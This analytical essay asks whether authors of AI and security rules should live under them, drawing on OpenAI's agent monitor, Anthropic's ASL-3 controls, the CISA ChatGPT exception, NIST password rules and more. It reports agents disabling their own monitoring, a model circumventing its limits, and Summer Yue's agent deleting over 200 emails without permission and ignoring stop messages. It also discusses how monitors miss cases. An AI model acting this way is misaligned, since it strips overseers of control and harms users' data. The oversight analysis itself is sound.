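OpenAI hasn't said whether the people who designed the monitor are under it. The coverage figure rules out a large exemption but not a small one. If "tens of millions" means 20 million sessions, 0.1% is 20,000. Twenty people each starting ten sessions every working day would reach that number in about five months. IT Brief UK attributes the gap mainly to custom-built and local setups, and OpenAI was working to close it. There is no evidence that the designers use such setups, though people who build tools for agents seem more likely than most to have them.

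If the monitoring covers its designers, they probably learn very little from it. Even if the monitor had read only ten million sessions, 1,000 moderate alerts would be one per 10,000 sessions. An employee who starts ten sessions a day would trigger one about once every four years, or less often excluding deliberate tests. The rest of the time the monitor interrupts nothing, so the designers have no selfish reason to loosen it.

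Being monitored might show the monitor's designers whether they mind being watched. The monitor reads everything an employee types to an agent, and people see only the conversations it flags. A designer knows this from building the monitor and may feel relaxed about it. A colleague who knows only that some system reads every session may be more careful about what they ask, and the designer wouldn't learn that from being monitored too.

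Reviewers are the people who feel this control. A thousand moderate alerts in five months is roughly ten every working day, and for each one somebody has to work out whether an agent misbehaved, made an innocent mistake or was part of a test. A designer would learn much more from a week of reviewing alerts than from a week under the monitor, because they would see its false alarms and some of the real incidents. They would still learn nothing about the cases the monitor never flagged, which is why the red-team tests matter.

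The risk that agents will change the monitor is a stronger reason to cover its designers than anything they would learn from being covered. Internal agents can sometimes reach the code and documentation behind the company's safeguards, and an agent working for the monitor's designers presumably has more opportunity than most to change it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two incidents in October 2026 in which agents had weakened its monitoring while carrying out routine work. Exempting the designers would remove the check from some of the sessions that most need it, with no noticeable change in daily work.

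OpenAI has since built a monitor that its staff do notice. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model that can work alone on a problem for very long periods. The model was persistent enough to get around some of its limits in ways that earlier tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI suspended access. Before restoring access, engineers added a monitor that follows a session as it develops, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue.

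A false alarm from the silent monitor takes up a reviewer's time, but one from this monitor stops the work of the person who started the session. OpenAI had made the first version deliberately cautious, and within weeks of restoring access it was tuning the monitor to interrupt people less. One would expect a company to respond this quickly when a control gets in the way of its own staff. The pauses could also bring back approval fatigue.

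OpenAI says the tuning hasn't weakened the safeguards. Before restoring access, it replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones and missed only minor cases. OpenAI doesn't report repeating that test after the tuning. It had seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since access resumed, but a few weeks of limited use is a short time to notice a rise in something rare.

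## Usage policies: rules for customers and rules for staff

OpenAI's monitor covers nearly all of its employees' coding sessions, but the company's public usage policy does not mention employees. Anthropic's and Google's policies don't mention their staff either. All three companies write these policies for people who use their products, so whether a policy binds an employee depends on whether that employee counts as a user.

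Anthropic's usage rules for customers probably apply to its staff too. Its *Usage Policy* covers "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services", which would include an employee typing a request into Claude Code. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, was more explicit. It defined deployment standards, the measures meant to keep the use of a model safe, as covering employees as well as customers.

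OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) cover "your use of OpenAI services" without defining "you". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers only the Google products that refer to it, so it would apply to an internal tool at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, only if that tool referred to it. Staff presumably also work under internal rules. OpenAI's monitor checks sessions against some of its internal rules, but outsiders can't compare those rules with the public policy.

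| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the policy covers | Anyone who submits inputs | "You" | Users of products that refer to the policy |
| Mentions the company's own staff | No | No | No |
| Exceptions the company may grant | Vetted users in cybersecurity and life sciences; some government customers | Specific partners, case by case | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses; large public benefits |
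| Published requirement that authors work under the customer version | None | None | None |

None of the three companies has published a requirement that the people who write its usage policy work under the customer version. Staff and customers can have different rules even in the same product, as with the employee build of Claude Code.

Requiring policy authors to follow their own usage policy might not teach them much. Most of the policy forbids things they have no wish to do, such as designing weapons or defrauding people, so they could obey it for years without noticing. It causes problems for people whose legitimate work resembles something forbidden, such as virologists and security researchers, because the classifiers that enforce it sometimes block them by mistake. A policy author with a background in law would rarely be blocked. Companies learn about these mistakes through feedback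 forms and appeals, which cover a wider range of work than the authors' own but miss people who give up without complaining.

Some clauses would also do little to constrain staff. Anthropic forbids users to bypass its guardrails, or to train an AI model on Claude's outputs, "without prior authorization". Its red teams attack the guardrails as part of their job, and its engineers train safety classifiers on attacks generated by a language model. Both groups have their employer's authorisation, so applying the policy to everyone at Anthropic would change their work little.

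### Staff access to less restricted models

AI companies also keep "helpful-only" models, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Researchers need these to measure a model's capabilities, since they can learn little about a model's knowledge of a pathogen if it refuses to discuss the subject.

In *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published survey answers from AI companies about the safeguards they require when staff use their models widely. Two companies said they give access to helpful-only models only for a limited time, to staff who apply with a legitimate research need. One of them also logs all inputs and outputs from internal use of its models and keeps the logs for at least 30 days. Another company said its safeguards depend on the product, the type of harm and the use.

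OpenAI chose none of the listed safeguards and referred instead to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Under that policy, a model with "Critical" capabilities would need extra protection during development even if OpenAI never released it, but OpenAI said it had no such model at the time. OpenAI's answer doesn't specify who at the company could use a less restricted model in 2025, or who had to approve that use. The two companies that require an application don't say who approves it either.

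Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is more specific about customers. An organisation that wants an exemption from some of the classifiers needs an existing relationship with Anthropic and has to pass checks on its legitimacy, security and record of following the usage policy. Anthropic keeps monitoring exempted organisations and can switch the classifiers back on.

Exempting staff from a rule usually leaves an organisation knowing less about how the rule works, but denying them access to helpful-only models can have the same effect. Somebody who writes rules about biological weapons and only uses the customer version will meet refusals, and may never find out what the model would have said without them. That author arguably needs the customer version to find false blocks and the unrestricted version to see what the blocks prevent. Temporary access suits this better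 than permanent access, since the author returns to the customer version by default. The written applications for access could also be useful, because each one explains why the ordinary model wasn't good enough for somebody's work. A company could read them together to find where its safeguards obstruct research.

### The rule for job applicants

In early 2025 Anthropic told candidates on its application form that it encouraged its staff to use AI at work, but asked them, "please do not use AI assistants during the application process". Candidates had to answer "Yes" to confirm. Anthropic said it wanted to understand their interest in the company without an AI system in between, and to evaluate how well they communicated unaided. It then asked why they wanted to work there and suggested an answer of 200 to 400 words.

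Willison (2025) reproduced this wording on 2 February. The rule covered both marketing and engineering jobs, according to 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications*. In May it still applied to about 200 job postings, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was open to updating it as AI tools advanced.

Anthropic replaced the rule on 10 July with *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025). Applicants should now write the first draft of their résumé and answers themselves, and may then ask Claude to refine it. For example, an applicant who led a project can ask Claude how to quantify its impact, but can't have Claude write the answer from scratch. Applicants may also use Claude to research the company and practise for interviews. They still can't use it in take-home assessments or live interviews unless Anthropic tells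 them otherwise.

Anthropic said that its staff use Claude every day, so it wants candidates who work well with AI. That was already true in February, when the form mentioned it, so it doesn't explain the timing. In *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, Burleigh (2025) suggests that the ban was hard to police and that lifting it gets candidates using the product. Burleigh also thinks lifting it was only fair, given how much Anthropic's recruiters use Claude. The difficulty of policing can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic kept the ban for take-home assessments, where cheating is about as hard to detect. Jimmy Gould, Anthropic's head of talent, wrote about fairness and bias and described the approach as an experiment, but didn't name an event that prompted the change. Embarrassment may have played a part, since the press had found the rule ironic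 from the start.

This is weak evidence for self-application. The people who wrote the original rule already worked at Anthropic and didn't have to apply under it, yet the company revised it within about five months. Outside criticism may have been enough to prompt the change. But the revision also brought the rule closer to how the staff worked. The new guidance says recruiters use Claude for tasks such as drafting job descriptions, interview questions and messages to candidates, and that a person wrote the guidance with Claude's help. People who work that way may have found it increasingly odd to forbid applicants to do the same.

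There is also a case against self-application here, since a rule meant to test people doesn't have to bind the testers, just as a driving examiner doesn't have to retake the test. If Anthropic's recruiters had written 300 words, without Claude, on why they wanted to work there, they would have learned how long it took, but not whether the answers helped them choose better colleagues or how many applicants had ticked "Yes" and used Claude anyway. I think this cheating matters more than the inconvenience, because such a ban takes up honest applicants' time and gives dishonest ones an advantage.

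In another part of hiring, Anthropic's recruiters do work under something close to the customers' rules. The current usage policy treats screening, ranking or rejecting job candidates as high-risk. Customers who use Claude for this must have a qualified person review its recommendations, and must disclose the use of AI to candidates. In its July 2025 guidance, Anthropic already told applicants how it used Claude and that Claude made no hiring decisions.

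### Security controls that fall on the lab's own staff

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted controls that mostly inconvenience its own employees. They are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

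The security half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole them could run the model elsewhere without any safeguards. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls, and four of those it describes would affect people's daily work.

Two-person authorisation applies to any employee who needs access to the weights. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key, gives a justification and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Someone who takes over one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights alone. The employee has to wait for approval, and the approver is in effect answering a permission prompt about a colleague, so approval fatigue is a risk here too. Anthropic gives no figures for how often approvers refuse.

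Limits on outgoing data rely on model weights being very large files. In a hypothetical example, a thief could copy out one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. At 10 megabits a second, it would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice the traffic and block it. Researchers who need to move a large dataset out of the same environment could run into the same limit. Anthropic called its first version of the limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time. Tracing how data leaves its systems had already made suspicious transfers easier to detect.

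Software allowlisting means company devices run only approved programs. This blocks much ordinary malware, but it also blocks harmless new tools until somebody approves them.

The fourth control covers changes to sensitive code, such as the security systems. Some changes need extra reviewers, particular teams own the most critical parts, and every change carries a cryptographic signature showing who made it. Claude helps review routine changes so that people wait less.

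Anthropic says that the controls on code changes work "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", but it offers no measurement, and the remark doesn't cover the other three controls. The report also says that 5.2% of employees work in security and related roles. That figure reflects the staff needed to run the controls, not the time the controls take from everyone else. A plan from October 2024, recorded in Anthropic's policy history (Anthropic, 2026), would have reduced that time by giving researchers tools to work without direct access to the weights. Researchers who didn't need access wouldn't have to wait for approval, and the weights would also be safer.

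The people who designed these controls would learn more from working under some of them than others. Allowlisting affects anyone with a company laptop. But a security engineer probably requests access to the weights much less often than a researcher who runs experiments on them, and so would underestimate the burden of those requests even without an exemption. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so some exemptions existed, but it didn't disclose who had them.

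### When the company finds its own rule too costly

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's latest rewrite of the policy, calls the ASL-3 limits on outgoing data a reasonable bet but worries that they drew effort away from many small, unglamorous security fixes. Staff also disagreed about the goal. Some thought the controls should stop even a technically skilled colleague with authorised access from stealing the weights. Others had a lower standard in mind, which Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the data limits.

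Authors who worked under the controls could easily have missed this confusion, because they knew what the controls were for. It also affected the people whom the controls slowed most. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended the policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand. The term covers employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, including everyone who uses two-person authorisation. That control still protected against an outsider who stole an employee's login, but the standard no longer required protection against the employees themselves.

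That amendment looks like what critics of self-application fear, because the company relaxed a demanding rule in the same month that it had to comply. Karnofsky defends the amendment by arguing that stopping such insiders was unrealistic in the time available. He may well be right, and a standard that nobody can meet gives no protection. But the judgement that this was unrealistic came from the company that would have had to do the work.

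Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one of its justifications was that the old version discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. An author bound by a rule can therefore avoid it without rewriting it, by deciding that its conditions haven't been met. Anthropic did the opposite in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 before establishing that Claude Opus 4 needed it. But the measures for the next level would have been far more expensive, and Karnofsky describes pressure on the company's risk assessments as it prepared for them.

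Karnofsky argues that companies should look for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". When a safety measure seems unreasonable to the people carrying it out, they tend to do only what it literally requires and turn against safety work in general. That is a good reason to consider friction, but weighing it against risk requires an honest estimate of the risk, which a company under commercial pressure is badly placed to make. Karnofsky also believes the old policy pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been, which is a reason not to loosen the rules too readily.

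### Chatbot rules at software companies

Companies that only use AI also write usage rules, usually with fewer people and less time. For *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations*, Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 managers at 11 organisations, most in Sweden and the others in Switzerland, India and the Netherlands. Two of the organisations were tiny, four were small or medium-sized and five were large. The researchers chose people with the authority to make or influence decisions about chatbots, so the interviewees are close to a sample of policy authors.

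At two of the large companies, lawyers handled the policy or outside consultants researched and drafted it. Smaller companies often couldn't afford that. Three of the 11 had a formal document, and most told people the rule in a meeting or an email. The rule could be as short as an instruction not to share confidential information. Managers at the smaller companies thought this approach worked well and hadn't caused misunderstandings.

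In a firm with a handful of employees, the person who sets the rule probably uses the same chatbot as everyone else, and so works under the rule without being required to. The good reports from small firms may mean that this helps, but the managers' own explanation, that small teams communicate easily, fits them equally well. The researchers didn't interview any of the employees who had to follow the rules.

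By contrast, lawyers or consultants who draft a rule may never do the work it affects. Khojah and colleagues point out that a ban on sharing production code can also stop developers from using a chatbot to repair that code, while still letting them use it to write new code. A developer would discover this the first time something broke, but a lawyer who drafted the ban to protect trade secrets might not realise that it also ruled out repairs.

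Training was the most common means of enforcement. An Indian IT services company repeats it every six months and adapts it to people's jobs, so software testers practise on testing examples. It also blocks outside chatbots with a firewall. Other firms relied on trust or bought subscriptions for people who needed them.

Some managers admitted that even a clear ban gave them little control over which tools engineers used on their own. Two companies, one in aviation and one in the car industry, responded by providing a safer chatbot, but they barely promoted it because of the cost. Khojah and colleagues conclude that firewalls are easier to enforce than trust but may lead to workarounds. They didn't measure how often this happens, and managers would be unlikely to know. A policy author who had to rely on the approved chatbot would at least find out whether it was good enough to keep people from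 using other tools.

At some companies the rules became looser with seniority. Junior engineers couldn't use chatbots until they had shown they could be trusted. The aviation company with its own chatbot gave people different versions according to their security clearance. Developers couldn't upload or analyse documents, but managers with higher privileges could. This means the people with the most influence over the restriction are the least likely to be subject to it, though there may be good security reasons for the arrangement.

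None of the 11 policies covered what happens to an employee who breaks the rules, or how to make sure a chatbot's output doesn't contain copyrighted material. The managers said this was because neither problem had come up yet, though they may not have known if one had. The companies that barred chatbots from development work wanted to keep employees' prompts in case they needed them later, but weren't checking whether the prompts followed the policy.

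## Two safety officials who used AI tools themselves

Looser rules for a senior person also caused trouble at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the US government's networks. In 2025 its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, blocked ChatGPT for most employees out of concern that sensitive information would leave federal systems. Madhu Gottumukkala became CISA's acting director that May and soon asked for and got an exception. In January 2026 Politico reported that he had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, which set off automated security warnings. The documents weren't classified but were marked "for official use only".

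### The exception at CISA

Gottumukkala is an imperfect example of a policy author because the block was already in place when he arrived. But he ran an agency that enforced it, and he had unusual influence over whether it applied to him. According to Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*, he made his request to CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer, so the people deciding worked in the agency he led. One official, quoted in TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), said Gottumukkala "forced CISA's hand". Corporate security managers make similar complaints about executives.

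The official was anonymous and may have had a grievance. Gottumukkala had clashed with the chief information officer, Bob Costello, and tried to remove him. CISA had also lost at least a third of its staff over the previous year. But CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT and had used it.

CISA and the officials give different dates. The agency's spokesperson, Marci McCarthy, said he had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". The agency said he last used it in mid-July, under a temporary exception it had granted to some employees. Weslan Hansen, a reporter at the technology outlet MeriTalk, pointed out that this doesn't match Politico's report of warnings as late as the first week of August. According to TechRepublic's summary of the officials' account, the sensors detected the uploads in August.

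Both accounts could be true if the sensors flagged July's uploads a few weeks late, though a system that slow would do little to prevent leaks. If the officials are right about August, he was still using ChatGPT after CISA says he had stopped. CISA's reply also leaves open whether the exception that let him use ChatGPT also let him upload restricted documents.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, put eight questions to Gottumukkala on 5 February and asked for answers by the 19th. Grassley asked which allegations were accurate, why Gottumukkala had needed the public version of ChatGPT, what limits CISA had set on his use and whether he had kept to them. Grassley also requested the documents and the findings of DHS's internal review, and wanted to know whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the files. His last question was whether Gottumukkala was still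 using the public version for government business.

The reason for the exception matters most in judging the harm it did. DHS had its own chatbot, DHSChat, which kept whatever employees typed inside federal networks. If DHSChat wasn't good enough for the acting director's work, it probably wasn't good enough for some of his staff either, and he was better placed than they were to press for improvements. Once he had ChatGPT, the block no longer affected him, and he had less reason to press for them.

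This fits the prediction that authors who can exempt themselves often will. However, CISA said that other employees had exceptions too, but hasn't said how many. If many employees in ordinary jobs had them, the exception had less to do with rank than the officials' account suggests.

Gottumukkala doesn't appear to have answered Grassley publicly. On 26 February, a week after the deadline, DHS moved him to a job at its headquarters. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) quotes a senior DHS official who praised his "remarkable job" and didn't suggest that ChatGPT was the reason for the move. He had other problems, including reports that he had failed a polygraph test, which he disputes. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Costello had stopped being chief information officer only hours earlier, but nothing connects that with the exception.

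In March, five House members asked for an independent investigation into how CISA had handled the polygraph, but their letter, published by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026), doesn't mention ChatGPT. Grassley (2026) wrote to CISA again in June, after a contractor reportedly left the agency's passwords and cloud keys on a public website. That letter mentions the February one but no reply, and still refers to "allegations" that the former acting director "may have exposed" sensitive information.

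DHS policy requires an investigation when someone exposes material of this kind, followed by a decision about discipline, which can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. Senior officials reviewed the uploads with Gottumukkala, but their conclusions aren't public, so it's hard to say whether the exception also protected him from consequences another employee would have faced.

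DHS exempted the acting director from its block, but its sensors still checked what he uploaded, which is how the department found out. An organisation that has to exempt someone from a permission system can still monitor them, and probably should, since an exempted person can do more damage.

### The rule Summer Yue gave her agent

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, worked under a rule she wrote herself. She was the only person it applied to, and it protected her own emails. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can manage email, calendars and other software. Krebs on Security (2026) explains that the agent is most useful when it has access to nearly everything its user does online. OpenClaw isn't a Meta product, and Yue wasn't testing or enforcing a Meta policy.

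Yue asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent behaved well for weeks on a test inbox where little was at stake. When she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails without asking. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer it was working on. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she later called this a "rookie mistake".

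The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. For an agent sorting email, the window has to hold the user's instructions, a record of the agent's work and the emails it has opened. When the window is nearly full, the agent's software compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a short summary.

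A summary has to leave most things out. Yue's condition was a few words long, and the emails around it may have run to hundreds of thousands of words. If the summary recorded that she wanted the inbox tidied and listed the emails that looked deletable, but omitted that the agent should wait, the agent would have had no indication that it needed permission. Yue would have had no reason to think the instruction was gone, because it would still have been on her screen.

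An example with invented numbers shows how much inbox size matters. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens, an average email takes up 500, and each compaction has a 95% chance of preserving the instruction.

| | Test inbox | Real inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 50 | 5,000 |
| Total length | 25,000 tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Compactions needed to read it all | 0 | at least 12 |
| Chance that the instruction survives | 100% | at most 54% |

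The 54% figure assumes that each compaction is an independent risk. This is probably too pessimistic, because an instruction that made it into one summary may be more likely to make it into the next. The figure for the test inbox doesn't depend on this assumption. If the conversation never fills the window, no compaction happens, so the instruction can't get lost that way.

For this reason, a longer test wouldn't have helped. The misses in the earlier developer's agent example were rare, so someone who worked under the control for enough years would eventually have encountered one. But Yue could have run her agent on the small inbox for years without it ever failing in this way. With each successful day, she would have grown more confident about the real inbox but learned nothing about what went wrong there.

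Compaction is only Yue's diagnosis, and Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she "believes" the larger volume triggered it. The agent may instead have disregarded an instruction that was still in its context window, as models sometimes do. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, since those were new. It may not have read them until it had finished what it was doing. If so, this was a second fault, which the test inbox had probably hidden because the agent waited for permission there and she had little reason to practise stopping it.

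Whatever the cause, the rule was weak because it existed only as a sentence in a conversation. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the software blocks an action until somebody approves it, even if the model has lost the instruction to ask. Yue could have protected her email in a similar way by giving the agent permission to read it but not delete it. James Wilson, the technology editor of a security news show, told Krebs on Security that too many people install OpenClaw without first isolating it, for example in a virtual machine. Isolation would have protected the rest of Yue's computer but not her emails, because the agent needed access to the inbox to do its job.

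### Real conditions without real stakes

Yue's test inbox was safe because the emails in it didn't matter, but it held too few of them for the test to be informative. She could have tested the agent on a full copy of her real inbox instead. The agent would have had just as much to read, and she could have thrown the copy away if something went wrong.

A single run on a copy of the real inbox might have missed the fault. On the invented figures, the agent would have finished without losing the instruction about half the time, while four separate runs would have exposed the fault roughly nine times out of ten. A copy also lacks some real conditions, such as new messages arriving while the agent works. For a company, copying a customer database to test an agent costs money and puts customers' privacy at risk. Even so, most organisations could test under conditions much closer to real use than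 a toy inbox.

The same problem affects people who write rules for others. An administrator may try out a permission rule for an afternoon on a small, tidy project, find that it works perfectly, and impose it on colleagues whose sessions run for days, without ever having worked under the conditions in which it fails. Anthropic's employees supplied useful incidents because they were doing their ordinary jobs, with real login tokens and shared computing clusters. A requirement that policy authors work under their own controls would therefore need to specify real work, because otherwise they could satisfy it with a demonstration.

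When an agent is tested on real work, the first failure does real damage. Yue found the fault by losing emails, which one person can tolerate, but a company whose agent is connected to a customer database couldn't tolerate a similar loss. Authors could limit the damage by capping how much an agent can do before someone checks the result, for example at ten deletions. The cap would have to be enforced outside the conversation, so that a summary couldn't drop it.

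### What the two officials could learn

Yue learned something about her rule, while Gottumukkala learned almost nothing about the one he escaped, which is roughly what the case for self-application predicts. But Yue's experience also shows the limits of that case. Taleb and Sandis want people to bear the consequences of the risks they create, and Yue bore almost all of them. She had every reason to write a good rule, and she sensibly tested it first, whereas Altman gave Codex full access after about two hours. She still didn't know, or didn't consider, how a larger inbox would affect the conversation. Her profession didn't prevent this, although it may have helped her work out the cause afterwards.

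The two cases also became public in different ways. Yue described the accident herself, in a post that drew nearly 10 million views. It would hardly have been news if she had not worked in safety. At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona the following week, the researcher Kate Crawford used it on the main stage to argue for better testing of agents and for audits that trace what went wrong, though in Crawford's version the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". Anonymous officials disclosed Gottumukkala's uploads about six months after they happened.

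These two cases made the news because they were embarrassing, so they can't show how often safety officials exempt themselves from their own rules or run into trouble under them. The difference in disclosure is still unsurprising, since Yue had lost only her own emails and could joke about it, whereas Gottumukkala had put government documents at risk and could expect to answer for it. People have the most reason to keep quiet about mistakes that endanger others, which are the ones an organisation most needs to hear about. DHS didn't have to rely on its acting director to come forward, because its automated warnings still applied to him.

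## NIST and the password rules

Password rules have a longer history than the AI cases, which are too recent to show what happens when people live under a bad rule for a decade or more. In the 2000s the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that publishes technical standards, issued advice that led organisations around the world to demand passwords with capitals, digits and symbols. NIST's own employees worked under password rules too, but the agency didn't reverse its advice until 2017.

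### The 2003 appendix

The advice comes from an appendix by Bill Burr, who worked in NIST's Computer Security Division. Press accounts date it to 2003. That December, the White House asked NIST in a memorandum for technical guidance on how people should prove their identity to federal systems online (NIST, 2004). Burr and his colleagues Polk and Dodson had a draft of *Recommendation for Electronic Authentication* (2004) ready in January, and NIST published the final version in June.

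The appendix estimates how hard a password is to guess, in bits of entropy. A password with 30 bits is as hard to guess as one picked at random from 2^30 (about a billion) possibilities. The calculation is simple for random passwords, but people don't choose at random, so Burr needed data on the passwords they did choose. NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* says that the agency had little such data and that system administrators who had some were "understandably reluctant" to share it.

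Burr instead used the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had asked people to guess the next letter in passages of English. Burr assumed that passwords resemble English text and adapted Shannon's results into a rule of thumb. The first character is worth 4 bits, the next seven 2 bits each, the ninth to the twentieth 1.5 bits each, and any others 1 bit each. A password gets 6 more bits if the system requires both capitals and characters that aren't letters (a composition rule), and up to 6 more if the system rejects common words and passwords.

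| Password | Estimated entropy |
|---|---|
| 8 characters, no rules | 18 bits |
| 8 characters, common passwords rejected | 24 bits |
| 8 characters, common passwords rejected, composition rule | 30 bits |
| 16 characters, no rules | 30 bits |
| 20 characters, no rules | 36 bits |
| 8 characters, chosen at random | about 52 bits |

By this estimate, 16 characters with no rules were as good as eight characters under both rules. The appendix suggested that many people might prefer a long phrase, but most organisations adopted the composition rule.

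An example in the appendix shows how much depended on the 6-bit bonus. The guideline required that an attacker have at most a 1 in 16,384 chance of guessing a particular user's password during its lifetime. For a 30-bit password, that allows about 65,000 wrong guesses. The example system locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses, so an attacker would need about 30 years to use them up. Without the composition rule, the password has 24 bits, which allows only 1,024 wrong guesses, or less than six months of attempts. If the bonus really was 6 bits, the composition rule turned a password that needed changing twice a year into one that was safe for decades. Burr had no data to check the size of the bonus and warned readers that the whole method was very rough.

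One example system in the appendix changes passwords every two years, and another changes them every ten. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, reports that the appendix recommended a change every 90 days, as many organisations came to require, but the published text contains no such recommendation. The practice of changing passwords regularly is older than the appendix. Bentham's Gaze, a blog with ties to the researchers who later studied NIST's staff, cites the computer scientist Gene Spafford, who traced the practice to military mainframes of the 1970s that weren't connected to a network.

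### Why the passwords were predictable

A composition rule blocks "password" but accepts "Password1". Burr predicted in the appendix that people would put the capital at the start and the punctuation at the end, or swap a letter for a similar symbol, such as "$" for "s". He also warned that rules demanding random-looking passwords would backfire, because people would write the passwords down and stick them to their monitors.

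Six bits means the attacker has to make 64 times as many guesses. But if people meet the rule by capitalising the first letter and adding one digit, an attacker who knows this needs only ten times as many. Regular changes have a similar weakness. The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong* points out that somebody who has to replace "Pa55word!1" may well choose "Pa55word!2", which anyone who had stolen the old password could guess.

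Burr therefore understood the main drawbacks of such rules when he wrote the appendix. He thought they would still do some good by eliminating many of the most obvious passwords, but he couldn't measure how much.

### A day of logging in

Ten years later, Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014) measured the burden of passwords on NIST's own staff. In *Authentication Diary Study*, they asked employees to record every time in 24 hours that they had to prove who they were, whether to a computer, a phone, a door or a guard. Recording personal logins was optional. Twenty-five people volunteered and 23 produced usable diaries. Thirteen of those were researchers with a computing background, and the rest included two system administrators and two administrative assistants. Participants noted how long each login took, what they used to remember the password, what went wrong and how frustrated they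 felt. Steves and colleagues interviewed 22 of the participants within a month.

The diaries contain 528 logins. Participants recorded between 4 and 40 each, with an average of 23, of which about 19 were for work. Something went wrong in 9% of the logins, and half of those problems were typing mistakes. The researchers estimated that a practised user takes about 14 seconds to type a username and password into a webmail page. At that speed, 19 logins take less than five minutes a day.

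The interviews show why people minded more than the five minutes alone would suggest. Ten participants complained about the automatic lock, which came on after 15 minutes without typing or moving the mouse, often while they were reading or thinking at the computer. Logging back in was easy and rarely failed, but it broke their concentration.

They also had to manage many passwords with different rules and expiry dates. Passwords for rarely used systems were the worst, because they could expire several times between uses. One employee considered setting a reminder to change the travel system password every two months, but worked out that this could mean six changes in a year without a single trip. The only benefit would be avoiding a delay of 5 to 15 minutes the next time the employee used the system.

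The participants found many ways to cope:

- Sixteen recorded passwords somewhere, 11 of them on paper. NIST allowed this if they kept the record safe.
- Twelve let a browser or computer remember some passwords, and five used a password manager.
- Many kept a fixed stem and changed one part when the password expired, for instance from "1" to "2". Two moved each character one key along the keyboard.
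- Several used the same password for more than one system, although NIST's training for new staff advised against it.
- Some changed all their passwords whenever the shortest-lived one expired. One estimated that this took at least half an hour and could take a whole day.

Many of these employees were computer scientists at the agency that had published the guideline, and they chose passwords much as the appendix had predicted. Knowing why predictable passwords are weak evidently didn't make it easier to remember a dozen stronger ones.

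Some also avoided work that required logging in. Two stopped using their NIST laptops because of the disk encryption login, and another stopped using a portable device. One worked from home less often because connecting from outside took several steps, including a code that changed every minute. Two avoided travelling for the same reason. Others checked email less when they were away, and one had stopped seeking software projects with outside institutions because security restrictions made it too hard to share code. One participant described having a good idea at home in the evening and leaving it until the next day.

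This was a small group of volunteers, and people who hate passwords were probably more likely to sign up. But the researchers thought participants might have held back criticism because their employer was running the study. People with less technical knowledge may also have coped less well. The diaries show that a control can burden people even when it nearly always works as intended, but not how common each problem was across the agency.

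### Who set the office rules

NIST's staff worked under password rules from several sources. Their main password expired every 90 days, and the same policy covered their computer accounts and laptop encryption. NIST's IT support staff ran some systems and project teams ran others. The Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, managed other applications with their own rules, which NIST couldn't change.

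Steves and colleagues don't say who wrote the 90-day policy, and nothing suggests that Burr helped write it. Burr's guideline was about people logging in to federal systems over a public network. Scarfone and Souppaya wrote NIST's 2009 draft advice on passwords within organisations, the *Guide to Enterprise Password Management*, and thanked Burr for his help.

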